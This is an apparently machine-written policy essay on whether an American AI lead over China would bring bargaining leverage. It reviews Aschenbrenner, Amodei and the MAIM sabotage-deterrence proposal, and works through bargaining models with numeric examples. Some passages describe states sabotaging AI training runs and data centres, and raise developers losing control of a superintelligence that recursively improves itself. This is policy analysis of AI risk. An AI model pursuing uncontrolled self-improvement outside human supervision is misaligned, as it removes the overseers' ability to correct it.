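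An agreement to slow down might not need much leverage either. If Chinese leaders also feared losing control of AI, they could accept limits for their own safety, much as Tegmark expects, and the main difficulty would be verifying that both sides complied. The first public response wasn't encouraging. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had criticised the September essay, in which Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. A ministry can easily denounce an American executive, so this doesn't tell us what China would accept in private. Still, Amodei was asking China to cooperate while proposing to hold it back.

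Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or considers how China would react to the overwhelming superiority he wants. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better. If so, the United States might never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

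Amodei's second essay suggests he thinks the United States already has a large enough lead over China to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his brief answer on China as saying that the United States has this advantage and other ways to restrain China. One precaution would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. A single wait of that length is between a sixth and a half of the lead Amodei estimates, but it would shorten the lead by less than that because developers could keep working without the new model's help.

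## What does the MAIM proposal assume about a lead?

Hendrycks and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's belief that a big enough lead in AI would let a state dictate terms, but they expect rivals to intervene before any state gets that far ahead. The more the leader stands to gain, the more reason China or Russia has to sabotage its project before it is finished.

### Two grades of superiority

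Under the MAIM proposal, superintelligence could give a state either of two grades of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could beat other countries' conventional forces but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome those weapons too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anybody else matters more than any single weapon.

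The two grades would give a state very different leverage. With subnuclear dominance, the United States might win a war over Taiwan, but threatening to attack China unless it closed its AI laboratories would put American cities at risk. The United States could demand almost anything if it had a strategic monopoly. Leverage would therefore jump once nuclear deterrence failed, much as in Aschenbrenner's account.

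Rivals have reason to fear a superintelligence whether or not its developers can control it. A government that controlled one could use it to dominate every other country, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia. If the developers lost control, everyone would be in danger, including their allies, and the promise wouldn't reduce that danger even if Russia believed it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

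We can put the rival's reasoning into a simple inequality. Say the leader's project has a chance p of giving it dominance, which would cost the rival D, and a chance u of ending in loss of control, which would cost the rival X. If sabotage has a chance s of stopping the project and costs the rival C on average, including any retaliation, then sabotage is worthwhile when

s × (pD + uX) > C

With invented values of s = 50%, u = 5%, D = X = 100 and C = 20, the left side is 7.5 when the leader is only slightly ahead and p is 10%, so the rival does better to leave the project alone. When the leader is far ahead and p is 60%, the left side is 32.5, and the rival does better to attack.

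A rival can threaten sabotage to demand inspections or a limit on the size of training runs, and the threat becomes more credible as the leader pulls ahead. A growing American lead can therefore give China more leverage while the United States is still developing superintelligence, as long as China can still carry out the sabotage. If the United States completes its superintelligence and can defend it, China loses that leverage and the United States gains the near-total leverage that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

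### Sabotage, and ways to contain it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that escalates if the target continues its AI project. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly degrade a training run, openly attack a data centre's systems or power supply, or bomb the building. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether anything more drastic is necessary.

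*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to sabotage rivals' bids for AI dominance whatever anyone recommends, and most of its MAIM proposals are meant to make this less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects would provoke an attack. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps helped by AI systems, would check that a data centre was running ordinary services and not being used in a bid for dominance.

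Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors, but not so well that a superpower couldn't get in. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that rivals could see heavy protection against sabotage as a drastic escalation. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would lock down the laboratories to stop China from stealing the American lead.

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. But he and his co-authors would accept a slow recursion later, if several states supervised it and had agreed how to share the benefits.

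The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The resemblance is loose, because MAD deters an attack through the threat of retaliation, whereas a state under MAIM acts before anyone has attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison. They hope MAIM will last for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

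### How far ahead is too far?

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to compete hard, even though they expect a large lead to invite sabotage. They advise it to secure its supply of drones, bring AI into its armed forces, and manufacture advanced chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's. They argue that a country can be strong without bidding for dominance. American chip factories would keep the country from falling behind, and rivals could tolerate them as long as nobody used the chips for a recursion.

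The MAIM proposal gives no figure for how large a lead rivals would tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get far ahead, since China was only about six months behind in the years to 2025 and AI was advancing at a manageable pace. A commenter who defended the proposal replied that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time. On this view, a small capability gap gives a rival little reason for sabotage, but a lead of a few months can become a large capability gap once AI begins recursively improving itself.

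At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, a tenfold advantage in effective compute equals a 12-month lead before an intelligence explosion, but only a 2.4-month lead once both countries are in one. If China would tolerate an American advantage of up to tenfold, the United States could stay exactly six months ahead throughout and still go from well within that limit to far beyond it.

This makes the advice on chips harder to follow safely. The chips that run a chatbot for millions of customers can also run thousands of automated researchers, so each new data centre shortens the time the United States would need to break out. China would have to judge the lead by what those chips could do as well as what they were doing. Military AI raises a similar difficulty, because a very successful American programme might produce subnuclear dominance, and it is unclear whether China would tolerate that.

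### Seeing the project

A rival can hold the leader back only if it meets four conditions:

1. It can see what the leader's project is doing.
2. It can damage the project.
3. It can do so in time.
4. The leader believes that it will.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies would mostly count chips and data centres and might miss a better algorithm. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised American policymakers because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying that tracks a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival may treat the spying as an attack.

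Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, because most large AI projects aren't bids for dominance. Suppose ten out of 200 projects are real bids. An agency that recognises 90% of real bids and wrongly suspects 10% of the other projects would flag nine real bids and 19 other projects. If its government attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of the attacks would be mistakes.

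Arnold also describes how the fear of an attack could cause one. If the Americans think China is about to strike because China believes they are close to superintelligence, they have a reason to strike China's projects first, and China can anticipate this.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence for it. They argue that governments would be frightened and badly informed with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would at least help. This is a reasonable defence of the proposals, but it does less to support the prediction that sabotage would stop any bid for dominance, because a rival can't stop a bid it can't see, whatever the cause of the poor visibility.

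Whether a leading state could also hide its strength at the moment of bargaining is a separate problem, which comes up later.

### Damaging it in time

David Abecassis assesses the proposal in detail in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting the most advanced AI work. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The deterring state must draw a red line that the other side has to cross to do what it wants, and must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. It must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh whatever the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to what it stands to gain or lose.

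Abecassis thinks a recursion is a poor red line because it comes so late. The step from an AI that writes software to one that improves itself may be short, and a government could take it so gradually that no single day would seem to justify an attack. He also finds the plan for inspections circular. A state would win inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crossed a line, but it would need inspections to tell when the rival had crossed it.

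Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it turned out to be faster, states could use inspections to set earlier red lines. They also think a state can start with vague warnings, make them more precise in talks, and if necessary use a small act of sabotage to show that the other side has gone too far. This partly answers the charge of circularity, since spying could support the first threats, and Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. This answer is weaker if the leader hardens its laboratories before the first threat.

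Abecassis's other main objection is that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers who noticed a corrupted training run could go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it might have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI work, which only slowed it down. He admits the sample is small.

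Sabotage that delays the leader while its rival keeps working shortens the lead, just as a pause for safety would. A six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, so if China were close behind, it might need only one successful attack. If the leader were two years ahead, the same delay would still leave it 18 months ahead, and China would have to keep attacking to catch up. A large lead therefore gives China more reason to attack but makes each attack less useful. If China stole the finished model, it could close most of the capability gap at once, and the commenter who defended MAIM counts such theft as a kind of sabotage too.

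Abecassis would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch and destroy. But that line would stop anyone from developing advanced AI, and the United States would have to give up the competition in chips that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

### Being believed

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that anyone would believe MAIM's threat. Mazarr restated their objections in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that no government could trust its intelligence enough to start a war based on it. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence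 before it was attacked could prevent the attack, so a state that expected to be quick enough might simply race.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect far fewer targets. They say the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. A rival could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides may be thinking of different tasks, because a handful of attacks might interrupt one recursion, while shutting down a country's whole AI industry would take many more. Even so, China would have trouble with the most drastic kind of attack. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, that the United States couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

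Retaliation is an even bigger problem for the rival. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage this by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress.

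Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same example for a different purpose. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, nobody knows exactly which attacks would trigger one, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They take this as evidence that a vague threat can deter, and perhaps it can. But if the threat has deterred China from attacking the power grid, it might also deter China from attacking the data centres.

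### When the threat isn't enough

A government could believe the threat and still go ahead. The RAND authors argued that a state loses its AI programme if it gives in and loses the same programme if a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Abecassis adds that the prize is enormous. If success is worth G to the leader, the attempt costs k, and sabotage stops it with chance s, then trying is better than giving up as long as

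(1 − s) × G > k

With G = 100 and k = 5, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the leader. A rival that can't reach that rate has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The threat of sabotage could steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and protecting its data centres would use up money it could have spent on research. In the example, if protection raised k to 20, sabotage would need to work only 80% of the time. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work, which is why the leader would buy it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would show its rivals that it meant to dominate them.

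In practice, they don't believe a state would press on at any cost, and Delaney gives some reasons to agree. American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, so the United States could slow down without falling behind. But politicians might call any such deal surrender. Wildeford and Delaney add that a deal would preserve the present balance of power, which some Americans hope AI will shift in favour of democracy.

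In his review, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds. These are one researcher's rough estimates, and he says that the premises affect one another.

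The size of the lead could also raise some of these chances and lower others. A bigger lead gives China more to fear, which might raise the first two to 90% and 70%. It also gives the United States more to gain by not backing down, which might lower the last to 40%. The product would still be about 25%, although a crisis and an American refusal to back down would both be more likely.

Delaney separates this forecast from whether MAIM would be good. Someone who wants it to work should favour keeping data centres remote and easy to spy on and making Chinese leaders more worried about superintelligence, while someone who would rather the United States won should favour hardening the data centres, threatening severe retaliation, and persuading China that it has nothing to fear. Which goal is better depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help make AI safe, and how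 good a future shared with China would be compared with one the United States controlled. Work on inspection methods is useful in either case.

### Alternatives from 2026

In his essay restating the RAND objections, Mazarr rejects the premise that Hendrycks and colleagues share with Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to reach factories and armies. A leader would then never have a moment of complete superiority, and its rival would never face sudden defeat, so the rival would have much less reason for sabotage. When he wrote, Mazarr saw little sign that officials in either country expected a moment of complete superiority.

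He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States keep up in AI, watch Chinese progress closely and make its society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, likewise concentrate on resilience and avoiding disaster in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

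Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so he wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. If progress is as gradual as he expects, this should make everyone safer. But he accepts that governments will act on what they believe, and that a single clear threshold could change their minds. Chinese leaders who expected a recursion might then see hidden, hardened data centres as preparation for one, and they would have to decide whether to attack while they still could.

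## Does bargaining theory say that more power brings better terms?

Chinese leaders facing that decision would compare war with the terms they could get instead. Political scientists' standard model of this choice supports part of what the three texts assume. In the model, more power brings better terms, but threats work only once the leading state's power passes a threshold, and beyond a certain point extra power may add nothing.

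### Why there is something to bargain over

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments ever fight when war is so expensive. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they could agree on something like that outcome beforehand and save the cost. He imagines two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 on average to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

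In the general version, the thing in dispute is worth 1. The leader would win a war with probability p and take all of it, and fighting costs the leader c_L and the rival c_R, whoever wins. So

value of war to the leader = p − c_L

value of war to the rival = 1 − p − c_R

Now suppose an agreement gives the leader a share x and the rival the rest. The leader prefers the agreement to war if x is larger than p − c_L. The rival prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_R, which means that x has to be smaller than p + c_R. Both therefore prefer it when

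p − c_L < x < p + c_R

The *bargaining range* is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c_L + c_R, the total the two sides save by staying at peace. As long as that total is positive, both sides prefer some deal to war.

In the case of AI, the two sides would be dividing control over how the technology develops and over the power that comes from it. Suppose war has a cost of 0.15 for each side and the leader has an even chance of winning. Both sides would then prefer a deal to war if it gave the leader a share between 0.35 and 0.65. If the leader's chance of winning, p, rises to 0.7, both ends of that range rise by the same 0.2, to 0.55 and 0.85. The leader would now fight rather than accept an even split, and the rival would give up a share of 0.8 to avoid war.

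The texts are right to that extent. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* reaches a similar result for a state that makes a single demand backed by a threat of war. If the state knows exactly how much the other side would give up to avoid fighting, it asks for that much and gets it. Strong and weak states then succeed equally often, but the strong ones ask for more.

The bargaining range moves one-for-one with p, the chance of winning a war, but p may not rise evenly with the length of an AI lead. If the first year of lead raised p from 0.5 to 0.55 and the second raised it to 0.95, the second year would move the range eight times as far as the first. Aschenbrenner's claims about weapons research are about how much a lead raises p, and bargaining theory can't be used to test them.

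### The threat has to beat the status quo

The two sides can also leave things as they are, without a war or a new agreement. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, builds this option into the model. Write q for the *status quo share*, what the leader already has before it makes any demand. If the rival refuses a demand, the leader has to choose between starting a war and carrying on with q. Its threat is credible only if

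p − c_L > q

The rival can refuse to give the leader better terms if it knows that the leader would rather keep what it has than fight. The leader's threat to fight is credible only if the gap between its power (p) and its present share (q) is larger than its losses from fighting (c_L), so more power alone doesn't guarantee better terms. Powell returned to the subject in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999).

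A very strong state can therefore have no leverage while a weaker one has some. Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 and war costs each state 0.15. A leader with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.75 from war, so if it already has 0.8, its threat to fight isn't credible. A state with only an even chance of winning expects 0.35, so it could credibly threaten war if it had just 0.2.

Slantchev (2014) shows in *National Security Strategy* that the two sides can't both have a credible threat at once. The rival's threat is credible only if 1 − p − c_R > 1 − q. Adding this to the leader's condition gives 1 − c_L − c_R > 1, which is impossible when war is costly. Often neither side has a credible threat. With q = 0.5 and both costs at 0.15, neither does when p is between 0.35 and 0.65.

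A lead can still be useful in this middle zone. If the United States fell far enough behind for p to drop to 0.3, China could demand concessions. Keeping p at 0.5 prevents that, even though it gains the United States nothing from China. The United States needs a much smaller lead to stop China from dictating terms than to dictate terms itself.

It is hard to say what q would be in a negotiation over AI. The United States already has most of the leading AI companies, and its allies make the most advanced chips, which suggests a high share. But if the demand is that China close its superintelligence programme, China holds everything in dispute. Sechser's model likewise assumes that the target owns the whole item.

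Whether this makes threats easier depends on what the leader would lose in a defeat. Suppose the leader has 0.7 of everything, wants the other 0.3, and would lose 0.15 by fighting, whatever the outcome. If it would also lose everything in a defeat, its probability of winning, p, must be above 0.85 for its threat to be credible. If it would keep its 0.7 even after a defeat, war would gain it 0.3p − 0.15 on average, so p need only be above 0.5. A leader therefore gets more leverage from threatening a limited war that it could survive losing, but a war with China over superintelligence might not stay limited.

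Research on past wars doesn't settle how much the status quo share matters. Powell cites studies that find equal power safer, others that find unequal power safer, and others that find no clear relation. He suggests that they may disagree partly because they left out the status quo share, since an unequal balance of power can be peaceful when the present shares match it. This is plausible, but he couldn't test it because he had no good measure of how much a state values what it already has.

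### A worked example

Suppose the leader already has half of what is in dispute (q = 0.5) and each side's cost of war is 0.15. The leader's threat to fight becomes credible once p, its probability of winning, exceeds q + c_L (its current share plus its cost of war), or 0.65. The share it then gets depends on which side can make a final offer that the other must either accept or reject by going to war.

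| Leader's chance of winning (p) | Value of war to the leader | Credible threat? | Leader's share if it makes the final offer | Leader's share if the rival makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | No (war is only as good as the status quo) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.65 |
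| 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The leader's leverage is its new share minus the 0.5 it started with. A lead that raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 gives it no leverage. Just above p = 0.65, a leader that makes the final offer can ask for about 0.80, so its leverage jumps from zero to about 0.30. Leverage then rises one-for-one with p until p reaches 0.85, where the leader can ask for everything and more power adds no leverage.

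If the rival makes the final offer, it concedes only enough to make war no better for the leader than accepting. The leader's leverage therefore starts at zero and grows slowly, without a jump, to 0.35 at p = 1.

A leader that makes the final offer gets better terms only as p, its probability of winning, rises from 0.65 to 0.85. The terms first jump and then improve gradually. This range covers two fifths of the span from an even chance of winning to certain victory.

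### Who gets to make the final offer

At p = 0.7, the leader gets 0.85 if it makes the final offer and 0.55 if the rival does. When the rival makes the final offer, p would have to rise to 1 for the leader to get 0.85. How the two sides bargain could therefore matter as much as a very large increase in power.

Fearon and Sechser both analyse cases where one side makes a demand and the other can only accept or fight, so the side making the demand can push the other to its limit. Powell lets the two sides exchange offers for as long as they like, and in his model the dissatisfied side gets only p − c_L, its expected payoff from fighting. The other side is happy with the status quo and can wait, while the dissatisfied side loses a little with every round it spends on terms it considers worse than war. The dissatisfied side therefore accepts the first offer that is as good as fighting.

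Sechser warns that small changes in the rules can alter the results of such models, and real governments have no rules about who makes the last offer. A leading state could try to make its offer final by limiting its own ability to back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, give the example of sending soldiers into a contested territory, so that withdrawing would be humiliating. But if both sides do this, they can end up in a war that neither wanted. In the 1750s the French and British governments both sent expeditions and built forts to claim the Ohio valley, and their forces clashed.

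Soldiers already in place also change which state has to start the war. In Fearon's version, one state takes what it wants, and the other has to decide whether to fight to get it back. The state that acts first doesn't need to prefer war to the status quo, so the threshold disappears. In the example, a leader with p = 0.6 could take 0.75 and the rival would let it. Powell rules out such moves by assuming that any use of force leads straight to war.

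Each version applies to a different part of an AI race. The United States can build a superintelligence, put up missile defences or stop selling chips without China's agreement, and China then has to decide whether to fight over it. But the United States can't close China's laboratories without either China's compliance or the use of force. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's strategies both require China to stop, so the threshold applies to them if they rely on the threat of war.

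Slantchev points out that a rival with no chance of winning can still inflict losses on the stronger side, which may concede something to avoid them. In the example, this concession is worth at most 0.15. Paul Kecskemeti made a similar point in *Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 RAND study. According to Slantchev, a senator apparently mistook the study for defeatism, and Congress banned spending tax dollars on the study of defeat or surrender.

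### A lead that makes war cheaper

AI might help the leader without improving its chance of winning. For example, if drones do the fighting and interceptors stop most missiles, the leader loses fewer people. If this lowers c_L from 0.15 to 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.55. At p = 0.6, where the leader previously had no leverage, war is now worth 0.55 to it, and it can ask for 0.75 in a final offer.

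If weapons that do more damage to the rival raise c_R from 0.15 to 0.25, the threshold stays at 0.65, because the leader is no more willing to fight than before. But a leader above the threshold can now ask for up to 0.1 more. Sechser assumes that stronger states both suffer less in a war and do more damage. If an AI lead has both effects, the largest demand a rival would accept could rise faster than p.

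The threat of nuclear retaliation could make c_L so large that q + c_L is greater than 1. The leader's threat would then not be credible even if the leader were certain to win.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what the two sides are fighting over, so the same damage counts for less when the prize is larger. A prize as large as world dominance might make even a terrible war seem worth fighting. If the stakes tripled and the damage stayed the same, both costs in the example would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. The leader's threat would become credible at p = 0.55, but the rival would also be more willing to fight. At p = 0.7, the largest share the rival would concede would fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

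### A settlement that can't be divided

The model also assumes that the two sides can settle on any share between 0 and 1. In *The Project*, China gives up superintelligence altogether, which leaves little room for compromise. Suppose the costs are the same as before, but the only possible outcomes are the present one, where the leader has 0.5, and one where China gives up everything.

If p is below 0.65, the United States would rather keep what it has than fight. If p is above 0.85, China would rather concede everything than fight. Between those values, the United States prefers war to the status quo and China prefers war to conceding, so they fight even though both know the odds. As the American lead grew, p would then pass through the range that leads to war before reaching the level at which China concedes.

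Fearon doubts that many disputes are all or nothing, because governments can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain. In principle, two princes could have taken turns on the throne, although this would have been politically unworkable.

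AI looks easier to divide than a throne. In the version of the deal that Aschenbrenner described to Patel, China gets a fixed ratio of computing power, which negotiators could set at any level. But if building superintelligence takes some minimum amount of computing power, a limit just below that amount might be little better for China than a total ban. The two sides could still trade other things, such as medicines or guarantees about Taiwan, if China thought these were worth giving up superintelligence for.

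### Where the three strategies sit on the curve

Aschenbrenner would make his offer at the top of the curve, where p is close to 1 and c_L is low because China's nuclear deterrent has been overcome. The model supports his view that China would have to accept almost any terms, but it also implies that an even larger lead wouldn't improve the terms. A leader in that position could keep everything, so in the model it has no reason to share. Explaining the generous terms he proposes requires something the model leaves out, such as the risk of a last-ditch attack or a wish for a settlement that China would accept as fair.

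If he is wrong about nuclear weapons, the United States might still be below the threshold, however good its conventional forces are. For example, if a leader has a 95% chance of winning a war but retaliation would cost it 0.6, war is worth 0.35 to it, and it can't credibly threaten to fight for more than the half it already has. This would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. If the leader then gains a strategic monopoly and the cost falls to 0.1, war is worth 0.85 and a leader making the final offer can ask for everything, which is the jump that the MAIM proposal assumes.

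Amodei seems to have in mind the range where more power brings better terms, since he expects the coalition's bargaining position to improve gradually. But that range starts only once the coalition is past the threshold, and below it, greater military superiority wins no concessions.

His carrot doesn't need a threat of war. If the benefits that the coalition offers are worth b to China, then China prefers a deal to the status quo as long as

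x < q + b

With q = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the coalition could get a share of up to 0.6 at p = 0.6, where its threats are worthless. The trade is worthwhile if the coalition loses less by sharing the benefits than the extra 0.1 it gains, which seems possible for things that are easy to copy, such as software or the formula for a drug. Since b grows with the lead in time, a longer lead could bring better terms through offers even if it brought none through threats.

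### One bargain, with everything known

In this model, both sides bargain once, know p and each other's costs, and keep whatever agreement they make. The model leaves out a lead that is still growing, a rival that can't see how strong the leader is, and a leader that might break its promises. Each of these could stop the two sides from reaching a deal that both would prefer to war.

Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that in the standard theory, bargaining breaks down because of shifts in power rather than imbalances. If power is not shifting, a very unequal balance is no more dangerous than an equal one. Even when one side has a 95% chance of winning a war, there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. On this view, a stable American lead of five years could be safer than a lead growing from one year to two.

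Debs thinks this account is incomplete, since very unequal states do go to war. He lists the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, the United States and Japan in 1941, and the United States and Iraq in 1990 and 2003. The stronger side had at least three times the weaker side's material capabilities in each case, and 77 times in one. Finland refused Stalin's demands for territory and bases, then ended up giving up more than he had first asked for. Sechser reports that the war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers, so both countries could have done better with a deal.

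Debs explains such wars with a formal model in which the two sides bargain twice, each unsure of the other's strength or resolve. A much stronger state expects a war to be short and decisive, after which it would never have to make concessions again. It therefore makes a harsh offer, and the weaker state may refuse in the hope of surviving the first attack and getting a better offer later. Debs supports this with the model and a study of the Pacific War, which is fairly thin evidence for a general rule. But if he is right, a leading state that expected its AI to bring victory within days might demand more than its rival would give, because it would not much mind fighting.

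## What would the rival do while the lead is growing?

Suppose China expects the United States to be much stronger in a year or two. It can keep the peace and bargain later from a weaker position, or it can take *preventive action*, which means going to war or sabotaging American AI projects now, while the two sides are still roughly equal.

The rival may prefer to fight now even if it is sure that nobody would ever attack it. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, quote Fearon's line that a declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side has grown stronger. The leader could promise to go easy on the rival later, but no court can enforce that promise, and a stronger leader will have reason to break it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to go back on it.

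In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when each side knows the other's strength and aims. Most formal models had blamed war on misjudgement, which he thinks gives an odd reading of some cases. In the 1930s, for example, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. As it learned more, it concluded that it would rather fight him than meet his demands. Chinese leaders who came to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence might likewise become more willing to fight.

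### How large a shift leads to war

We can extend the earlier example by letting the two sides bargain every year. As in Fearon's model, rejecting an offer means war. War settles the matter for good and costs each side 0.15 a year. The leader's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 today, but both sides expect it to be higher from next year on. Each side values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year.

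If the rival fights now, it gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 a year on average.

To value peace, note that a benefit of 1 every year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. This year therefore accounts for a tenth of the value, and all later years for nine tenths. The most the leader can offer this year is everything in dispute. If the rival then gets a share y in every later year, peace is worth at best

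0.1 + 0.9y

The rival fights if this is less than 0.35, which means if it expects y to be below about 0.28.

If the leader makes the final offers in later years, the rival will get only what it could get by fighting then, so y = 1 − p − 0.15, which falls below 0.28 once p passes about 0.57. If the rival makes the final offers, it has to give the leader only what the leader could get by fighting, so y = 1 − (p − 0.15), which falls below 0.28 once p passes about 0.87.

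The two thresholds differ by 0.3, which is what the two sides together save each year by not fighting. Whether the rival fights today depends on how much of that saving the leader will let it keep. Suppose p will rise to 0.7. If the leader then left the rival 0.3, it would prevent a war and still keep 0.7, twice what it would get by fighting today. But a leader making the final offers at p = 0.7 can take 0.85, and the rival fights today because it knows this.

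The table shows what the leader gets on average over all the years, including whatever it gives up this year to keep the peace.

| Leader's chance of winning from next year (p) | Leader's average share if it makes the final offers | Leader's average share if the rival makes the final offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 (war now) | 0.50 |
| 0.87 | 0.35 (war now) | 0.65 |
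| 0.95 | 0.35 (war now) | 0.35 (war now) |

A leader that makes the final offers gains nothing from an expected rise in its power. The rival can always get 0.35 by fighting today, so the leader has to concede that much in advance, and a rise beyond 0.57 causes war. If the rival makes the final offers, a larger expected lead gets the leader better terms, but an expected lead beyond 0.87 also causes war.

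These thresholds are low because the example gives so much weight to future years. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) uses a two-period model in which the leader makes the offers. The leader's chance of winning would have to more than double for the rival to fight, because the rival has only one later period to worry about. An AI lead that could become permanent is closer to the example with many years.

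### Fast, slow and uncertain shifts

The strategy texts predict large shifts in power, which could come much faster than the one in the example, where power changes after a year. If the shift were only a month away, the most the leader could concede before then would be worth less than 0.01, and the rival would fight once it expected p to pass about 0.51 instead of 0.57.

A slower rise can be safer. If the leader makes the final offers, a jump from 0.5 to 0.81 in one year causes war. A climb to 0.57, 0.64, 0.72 and then 0.81 in successive years can avoid war, because the rival never loses too much in any one year. But in each year of the climb, the leader would have to give the rival more than nine tenths of what is in dispute. The United States seems very unlikely to do this while it is becoming stronger.

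A gradual shift can also cause preventive war if it goes on long enough, as the political scientist Colin Krainin showed in 2017. Suppose the rival makes the final offers and p rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and then to 0.96. Neither step would cause a war by itself. But even if the rival gets everything for the first two years, that is worth only 0.19 to it. Its share after that is 0.19 a year, which adds about 0.15. The total is just under the 0.35 it would get by fighting at the start, so it fights then.

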